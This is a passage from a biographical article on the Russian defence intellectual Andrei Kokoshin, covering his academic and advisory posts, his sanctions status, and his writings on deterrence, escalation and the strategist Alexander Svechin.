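In the same interview, Kokoshin discussed North Korea, which had just announced its first nuclear test. He declined to judge whether the test had worked until he had seen the data. He wanted the United States to talk to the North Koreans directly, as it had in the 1990s, alongside the existing six-country negotiations. He thought the other five countries could agree on some sanctions but that it would be a grave mistake to bring in issues such as the nature of the regime. American and North Korean negotiators did meet in Berlin in January 2007, and a month later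 the six countries reached a deal to shut down North Korea's main reactor. The direct talks evidently helped, but the deal collapsed within two years or so.

In his last term, from 2008, Kokoshin was first deputy chairman of the committee on science and high technology and a deputy head of United Russia's group in the Duma. The biographies that list these senior party positions do not connect him with any particular bill or inquiry.

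### The Faculty of World Politics

Russian law allows members of parliament to teach and do research, and Kokoshin had an academic career alongside his political one. In 2003 he became the first dean of the Faculty of World Politics at Moscow State University, the country's largest and best-known university.

The university's academic council voted to create the faculty on 17 March 2003, and the first students arrived that September. Sidorov, in *A Welcome Message from the Dean of the School of World Politics*, says this happened quickly because the president, the leadership of the Foreign Ministry and other state bodies had approved the idea. He says the faculty's purpose was practical from the start, because the state needed people with a broad outlook, good foreign languages and a full university education who could also do analysis.

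Russia already had a school for diplomats, the Foreign Ministry's MGIMO. The new faculty offered training closer to what Kokoshin had received as an analyst at ISKAN. He also headed the faculty's department of international security.

The faculty teaches international relations at bachelor's, master's and postgraduate level. According to Lomonosov Moscow State University, the faculty has about 200 foreign students from 30 countries, who make up over 15 per cent of its students. This implies a total of fewer than about 1,350 students, which is small for the university.

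Kokoshin's deanship ended in 2019, according to biographical summaries, though he continued to head his department. Andrey Sidorov is now dean, and the faculty still teaches the same subject. Its best-known figure is now its president, Leonid Slutsky, who chairs the Duma's committee on international affairs and leads the nationalist Liberal Democratic Party. Like Kokoshin, Slutsky used to chair the committee on the CIS.

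### The Academy and the Higher School of Economics

The Academy of Sciences elected Kokoshin a full member in 2006. HSE University's *Andrey Kokoshin*, a staff profile, gives the title as "Acting Member", a mistranslation of the Russian term for a full one. Kipp's entry describes Kokoshin as he was before that election, which is why it mentions only the Academy of Natural Sciences. Kokoshin belongs to both academies, as RIAC's *Andrei Kokoshin* confirms. (RIAC, the Russian International Affairs Council, is a Moscow think tank with close links to the Foreign Ministry, and Kokoshin is one of its members.)

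In the early 2000s Kokoshin directed the Academy's Institute for International Security Studies. *Andrei A. Kokoshin*, a Lomonosov Moscow State University biography from his years as dean, also lists him as academic secretary of the Department of Social Sciences. An academic secretary heads one of the departments into which the Academy groups its members by discipline.

According to biographical summaries, Kokoshin became a deputy president of the Academy on 2 November 2022. Six weeks earlier, its members had elected a new president, Gennady Krasnikov, who came from the microelectronics industry. Deputy presidents are appointed and rank below the elected vice-presidents.

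The Academy he helps to run is much weaker than the one he joined as a young man. A 2013 law took away its research institutes, which now answer to a government ministry. The Academy now mostly provides advice and expert review, including assessments of state-funded research. A deputy president can therefore influence what it tells the government, but does not direct laboratories or large budgets.

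Kokoshin has also worked since 2008 at the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a state university in Moscow that economists founded in 1992 to bring Western social science to Russia. He is deputy to its academic supervisor, Yaroslav Kuzminov, who was rector for its first three decades. He also sits on the university's academic council and directs its Institute for Advanced Strategic Studies.

The institute has a low public profile, and HSE's page on Kokoshin gives its name without describing its work or clients. Kokoshin's 2013 book on national security, which HSE published jointly with the Faculty of World Politics, had an editorial board that included Yuri Baluyevsky, a former chief of the General Staff, Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the land-based missile forces, and the rector of MGIMO. Kokoshin was writing at a civilian university, but the board's membership suggests that the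 likely readership included soldiers and diplomats. It does not prove that the institute itself works for the armed forces.

In late 2026, at 81, Kokoshin still holds his positions at HSE and the deputy presidency of the Academy. Math-Net.Ru continues to list both Moscow State University and HSE as his employers.

### Advisory seats and sanctions

Kokoshin also advises the state directly as a member of the scientific council attached to the Security Council, whose staff he ran in 1998. President Putin renewed the scientific council in April 2024. T-invariant's *Council of Elders* reviewed the biographies of all 174 members and placed Kokoshin, at 78, in what it considered probably the most influential group, people over 70 with a background in the military or the security services.

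T-invariant, an independent outlet that covers Russian science, harshly criticised the council as a whole. The members' median age was 63.5, and the outlet found no specialists in artificial intelligence or drones among them, two years into a war in which drones had become central. A source from the space industry called the council "a dormant institution" that he had never come across in his work, though he thought some members could be useful if it ever became active. The council has 174 members, so a seat on it is a sign of good standing more than of influence.

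The second body, which is closer to Kokoshin's old job, is the scientific and technical council that advises the Military-Industrial Commission. The commission coordinates Russia's weapons programmes and arms factories. War & Sanctions' *KOKOSHIN Andrey Afanasyevich* (2025) lists him as a member of the council. War & Sanctions is a catalogue that Ukrainian military intelligence keeps of people and companies it connects with Russia's war, so its compilers have a motive to include even those with weak links to the war. Still, Kokoshin's membership is plausible, given his background.

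The entry lists the United States and eight other jurisdictions under a sanctions heading, but almost certainly not all nine have imposed sanctions on Kokoshin. War & Sanctions' *TYULIN Andrey Evgenievich* (2025), the entry for the advisory council's chairman, lists the same nine in the same order, and both pages include a label for countries that have not yet acted. The list looks like a standard form on which the site marks each country's position.

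OpenSanctions, a database that combines official sanctions lists from many countries, is a better check. As of January 2026, its record for Kokoshin contains no entry from any government's sanctions list. The database imports the US Treasury's list every day, so an American listing should have appeared. The record classes him as a politically exposed person, which means only that he has held high office, and as a person of interest, a label that comes from the Ukrainian catalogue.

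Kokoshin was apparently not under US sanctions at the start of 2026. Slutsky has been under them since March 2014, when the United States sanctioned a group of officials and politicians over Crimea.

### Western contacts

For at least a decade after he left the Kremlin, Kokoshin was well known in American arms-control circles. SourceWatch's *Andrey A. Kokoshin*, a wiki page, lists him on the international advisory board of the Freeman Spogli Institute, Stanford University's centre for international studies, in October 2007. It also lists him as a director of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington foundation that the media owner Ted Turner and former senator Sam Nunn set up in 2001 to reduce the danger from nuclear and other weapons. The evidence for this second post is thin, since SourceWatch gives no date or reference, but it fits his career. The foundation wanted Russian partners,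 and he had been discussing nuclear weapons with Americans since the 1970s.

Kokoshin's current profiles list only Russian affiliations. His American ties may have lapsed gradually as board terms ended and he grew older, or they may have ended when relations broke down after 2014 and Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

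## Books and arguments on war, deterrence and technology

Kokoshin kept writing in every post he held. Mehdiyeva (2022), reviewing his book *The Problems of the Applied Theory of War* for the NATO Defense College, puts his output at more than 160 books and papers. Many of them rework earlier ones. He returns most often to how politicians and generals should share the work of strategy, and to how a crisis could become a nuclear war.

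### Army and Politics (1995)

Kokoshin was first deputy defence minister when he published *Army and Politics*, a history of Soviet military thought from 1918 to 1991. The MIT Press edition, *Soviet strategic thought, 1917-91* (1998), is a revised translation. He traces Soviet ideas about threats, future wars and the balance between attack and defence through the power struggles of the time, and ends with the place of military power in Russia's future security.

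Kokoshin's case for political control of strategy starts from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote in the early nineteenth century that war is the continuation of policy by other means. If so, politicians must decide what a war is for. Kokoshin accepts this but thinks Russian writers have neglected the other half of the relationship. In his 2013 book, in a chapter that builds on *Army and Politics*, he writes that politicians and the army have duties to each other and are not like a rider and a horse. Politicians must give the army clear aims, and generals must tell politicians fully whether their forces can achieve those aims.

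Kokoshin takes an example from Yevgeny Martynov, a general who wrote about the Crimean War. Russia's domestic policy had done much to cause its defeat before the war began. When about 60,000 allied troops landed in Crimea in 1854, Russia had an army of 1,335,000 but could not get enough of it there in time, mainly because it lacked good roads. Its weapons were out of date because its industry was weak, and its soldiers lacked initiative because society discouraged it.

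Political control can also do harm. Stalin controlled the Red Army completely, and in 1946 he wrote to a military historian, Colonel Razin, that the Soviet Union should end its "undeserved respect" for German military authorities. According to veterans whom Kokoshin cites, the letter practically stopped serious study of the German operations that had inflicted heavy losses on the Red Army. Generals can hardly report honestly to a leader who punishes them for it, so Kokoshin's scheme works only if politicians are willing to listen, and it has no way to ensure that they are.

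General Makhmut Gareev, a leading Soviet and Russian military theorist, reviewed the book at the end of 1996 in the Defence Ministry's journal *Military Thought*. (The same issue carried an article by Kokoshin on military reform.) Gareev objected that, despite talk of partnership and disarmament, most leading states and the former Soviet republics were still pursuing their own interests and strengthening only their own security. He wrote that the old causes of war remained and that the world was not ready for Gorbachev's "new thinking". Kokoshin later moved a long way towards this position, and by 2020 he was citing Gareev as a master of Russian military science.

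Kipp noticed a different weakness, that the book never mentions the war in Chechnya, although it went to press in August 1995, eight months after Russia sent its army there. The book's history stops in 1991, which partly excuses the omission, and as a serving deputy minister Kokoshin could hardly have criticised the campaign in print. But his subject was how politicians should use an army, and Chechnya was the example Russian readers had in mind.

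### Alexander Svechin

Alexander Svechin is the Soviet thinker who matters most to Kokoshin. A tsarist officer, Svechin fought against Japan and in the First World War, then taught strategy to the Red Army. Stalin's police shot him in 1938, and his books went out of use for decades. Kokoshin published an article on Svechin's ideas about war and politics in 1988. The English edition of Svechin's main work, *Strategy* (1992), includes an introductory essay by Kokoshin and Larionov on how Svechin's reputation recovered.

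Svechin distinguished a strategy of destruction, which tries to defeat the enemy in two or three great operations, from a strategy of attrition, which wears the enemy down over a long war in which factories, manpower and alliances count for as much as battles. He expected a long war and thought the Soviet Union should begin it on the defensive and attack later. This appealed to Kokoshin, probably because a long war needs a government that can organise the whole economy, while generals might manage a short one largely by themselves. Svechin wanted what he called an "integral commander" to combine political, economic and military leadership.

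In reply, Mikhail Tukhachevsky and other Red Army leaders admitted in 1928 that the next war might become a long deadlock, but they expected tanks and aircraft to break through and destroy the enemy's forces in one deep operation after another. The war of 1941–45 partly supported both sides of the argument, since it was a war of attrition that the Red Army won with deep operations.

Kokoshin returned to the subject in a full biography, *Alexander Andreevich Svechin, an Outstanding Russian Military Theoretician and Military Leader* (2013), which covers Svechin's views on attack and defence and his forecasts of the Second World War.

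### Technology, sovereignty and decisions, 2006–2013

Between 2006 and 2009 Kokoshin wrote several works on the "revolution in military affairs", or how precision weapons, sensors and computers have changed warfare. He stressed that a precision missile's effectiveness depends on the network that supports it, including reconnaissance, targeting and satellite navigation. A country that buys the missiles but neglects the satellites wastes much of its money. Much of the network also has civilian uses.

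In the same period he developed the idea of "real sovereignty", a state's ability to run its own domestic, foreign and defence policy in practice and not just in law. Few countries have it in full, since most depend on a stronger ally for their defence. Nuclear weapons are very important on this view, and in 2024 Kokoshin quoted Putin's claim that they had helped Russia keep its sovereignty in the 1990s.

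This measures sovereignty by power, but a weak state has the same legal right to choose its alliances as a strong one. A government that doubts whether its neighbour is really sovereign may soon doubt that right too.

The 2013 volume on security, which had a print run of 600, is more practical. Kokoshin discusses how leaders make decisions when they lack full information and must rely on experience, imagination and a staff with a long memory. He also writes about intelligence, which he used to receive himself. During the Cold War the rival services put more and more effort into spying on each other, and prized what they learned because the work was so risky. Kokoshin thinks this was often not the information that leaders most needed.

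He also draws a lesson from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when both sides raised the alert level of their forces. Doing so made military sense and put pressure on the opponent, but it also made an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. The safeguards against such a launch work best when tension is low.

### War, victory and escalation

Kokoshin's most general book is *Problems of the Applied Theory of War* (2018). He examines war as a continuation of policy, a condition of society, a clash between states and their military machines, a realm of uncertainty, and a task of management. He treats organised violence as the defining feature of war. He doubts that "hybrid war", the mixing of military force with propaganda, sabotage and other means, is new, although he accepts that cyber operations are. He thinks the term is most useful for armed violence that stays below the level of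 a limited conventional war.

As Mehdiyeva points out, this was at odds with the belief of many Western analysts that Moscow now favoured non-military methods. The invasion of Ukraine in 2022 suggests that Kokoshin's view was more accurate. However, he departed from his own definition in 2024, when he wrote that the West was waging a full-scale "economic and psychological war" against Russia as well as a proxy war through Ukraine. Only the proxy war involves organised violence.

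Kokoshin's concept of victory is harder to define. He follows Clausewitz in arguing that the fighting should destroy the enemy's armed forces. But he also wants leaders to keep reassessing their political aims during a war, which implies that an army can win its battles even if the war fails. In 2004 he published a book on the political meaning of victory, but neither of the two reviewers of the 2018 book quotes a definition from it.

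Kokoshin also describes how a conventional war could grow into a nuclear one. The American strategist Herman Kahn had set out an "escalation ladder" of 44 steps in the 1960s, and Kokoshin reduced it to ten. "Nuclear conflict" begins on the seventh step, where a state threatens others with its nuclear arsenal without firing it. On the eighth, it sets off a weapon over empty land as a demonstration. On the ninth, it uses shorter-range nuclear weapons, at first against military targets, and the tenth is an all-out strategic exchange. By this definition, the war in Ukraine became a nuclear conflict in 2022, when Putin began making nuclear threats.

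A ladder suggests that leaders can stop on any step. Kokoshin recognises that stopping is difficult, because neither side wants to lose face and communications may fail. But the ladder is also hard to reconcile with his older picture of stability as a barrier that, once crossed, leads to nuclear war. If that picture is right, leaders cannot count on stopping at the eighth or ninth step.

In a 2020 article in the philosophy journal *Voprosy Filosofii*, Kokoshin wrote that a nuclear war could come from irrational pressures rather than a considered decision. He argued that such a war would still be a continuation of policy, as Clausewitz said of war, but the policy would be irrational. In most of the article, he attacks military writers who reason about war as if politics and society did not affect it. He thinks such reasoning often made Soviet forecasts fail between the world wars, when officers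 rarely studied politics and civilian scholars rarely studied military subjects.

The two reviewers of the 2018 book read it very differently. Zolotarev, a retired major general, praises it chapter by chapter and comes closest to criticism when he suggests that Kokoshin might also study the British, French and German forces. Zolotarev worked at the faculty where Kokoshin was then dean, and the faculty's journal published the review.

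Mehdiyeva also admires the book, but mainly for what it might reveal about the Kremlin. She picks out a passage that Zolotarev does not mention, where Kokoshin warns that tight political control, together with officers' fear of their superiors, can stifle initiative in the Russian army. Her review is more useful than Zolotarev's, although she treats Kokoshin as a guide to official thinking two decades after he left the government's senior security posts.

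In 2021 Kokoshin published a longer study of escalation with Yuri Baluyevsky, Viktor Yesin and Alexander Shlyakhturov, a former head of military intelligence. The study extended the escalation ladder to 17 steps, which gives a leader more points at which to pause but also gives the opponent more signals to misread. Kokoshin has since cited it in arguing that escalation belongs in both the theory of strategy and Russia's defence plans, and that those plans should include measured demonstrations of force.

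### Nuclear and non-nuclear deterrence (2024)

Kokoshin set out his current position in *Strategic Nuclear and Non-Nuclear Deterrence in Russia's National Security Policy*, an article in the faculty's journal. He sees no replacement for nuclear weapons as a deterrent. To judge how many Russia needs, he borrows three measures from the weapons designer Yuri Trutnev: the total explosive power required, the share of the force that survives a first strike, and the share of the surviving weapons that gets through the enemy's defences.

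Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads. If 30 per cent survive a first strike and 80 per cent of those get through, 240 arrive. If its leaders instead launch while the enemy's missiles are still in the air, and 90 per cent of the warheads get away, 720 arrive at the same 80 per cent rate. Kokoshin values the early-warning system highly because the threat of such a launch makes a disarming strike look even less promising.

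A rapid launch would give leaders only minutes to decide, and they would have to trust their sensors. Kokoshin calls for a system that provides reliable information under any conditions, but no system can guarantee that. In September 1983 Soviet satellites gave warning of American missiles that did not exist, and a duty officer had to guess that the alarm was false. Kokoshin's own remarks about alerts in the Cuban crisis are a good argument against relying on a rapid launch.

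The second half of the article concerns non-nuclear deterrence, the threat to use long-range conventional weapons against valuable targets. Kokoshin says he discussed it with colleagues in the 1990s and first proposed it in print in 2003, as "pre-nuclear deterrence". It is meant to give Russia a way to answer a serious conventional attack without using nuclear weapons. If Russia had only a nuclear response, an opponent might doubt that it would respond at all and could keep escalating, which Kokoshin calls escalation dominance. In 2009 he, Vladimir Potapov and Alexander Savelyev suggested presenting a conventional missile strike as a last warning before the selective use of low-yield nuclear weapons.

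Russia's military doctrine adopted the term non-nuclear deterrence in 2014. Kokoshin admits that it is in many ways much harder to arrange than nuclear deterrence. The attacker must find the right targets, hit them accurately and make the political message clear, which requires many scenarios and computer models.

The warning could easily be misread. One of the missiles he lists, the Kh-555, is a conventional version of the Kh-55, which was built to carry a nuclear warhead, so a country under attack might not know which version was coming. Russia has also fired missiles of this type at Ukraine since 2022. Kokoshin says this proved their value in combat, but using them regularly also makes them poorly suited to serve as a last warning.

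Some of Kokoshin's current ideas date from the 1980s. He still judges a nuclear force by what would survive to retaliate, and still expects cheap countermeasures to defeat missile defences. In a 1989 book, he had already noted Deputy Defence Minister General Vitaly Shabanov's view that accurate conventional weapons were approaching the power of small nuclear ones.

His view of conventional forces has changed much more. In the safest of the models he and Larionov set out in 1988, neither side could strike deep into enemy territory. By 2024 he wanted Russia to have that ability as a deterrent. He also approvingly quotes two military specialists who say Russia should threaten pre-emptive strikes as well as retaliation. He calls Russian policy defensive, but a neighbour within range of the missiles would find this hard to believe. He and Larionov described the same difficulty in 1988.

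In the 1980s Kokoshin worked with American scientists on stability. In 2024, however, he cited Putin, who had dismissed Washington's interest in arms talks as demagogy, and he proposed no treaty himself. Instead of negotiation, he recommended "strategic gestures" (Svechin's term), such as missile tests, bomber flights and exercises. He said planners should first check how each gesture would affect stability.

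### Artificial intelligence

Kokoshin has published little on artificial intelligence for someone who supervised a laboratory in the field in the 1980s. His clearest statement is a three-page paper from 2019, based on a talk to the Academy of Sciences. He wrote that AI was in its third wave of enthusiasm. Some people expected it to change warfare as much as combat aircraft or even the atomic bomb had, and he called this a hypothesis that needed careful research.

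He was most interested in command, where AI could help at every stage of a decision, from collecting information to comparing options and checking that units carry out their orders, so that one side completes the decision cycle before its opponent. He also saw uses in cyber defence, disaster response and counter-terrorism, including systems that identify potentially dangerous people by their behaviour. He warned that such systems depend on large, detailed sets of past cases, which are expensive to assemble, and that autonomous systems need special study because of their risks.

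The paper predates the spread of large language models and does not discuss AI in the control of nuclear weapons. The 2024 article on deterrence does not discuss this either, although its subject includes early warning and launch decisions made within minutes. In the 2018 book he treated AI as one of several technologies making war more complicated.

### The 2026 book on Svechin

Kokoshin's latest book, *Alexander Andreevich Svechin and His Military-Theoretical Legacy*, came out in 2026 from Krasnaya Zvezda, the Defence Ministry's publishing house. Colonel General Vasily Trushin, a deputy chief of the General Staff who chairs its scientific committee, reviewed it that July in the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*. Trushin says Kokoshin used records from the Defence Ministry, military intelligence, the FSB and the Supreme Court.

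Trushin calls Svechin a prophet. He argues that the Soviet Union eventually had to adopt the strategy of attrition, and that Stalin's wartime headquarters was the "integral commander" Svechin had asked for. He also says the country should have begun the war with Nazi Germany on the defensive, as Svechin advised, and that it lost many lives by ignoring him. This is a fair judgement on the strategy, but the second edition of *Strategy* dates from 1927, six years before Hitler took power, so Svechin was writing there about long wars in general rather than a war with Nazi Germany.

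Trushin agrees with Kokoshin that Svechin can rank above Clausewitz. This view is new for Kokoshin, who in 2018 called Clausewitz's *On War* the greatest work of its kind ever written.
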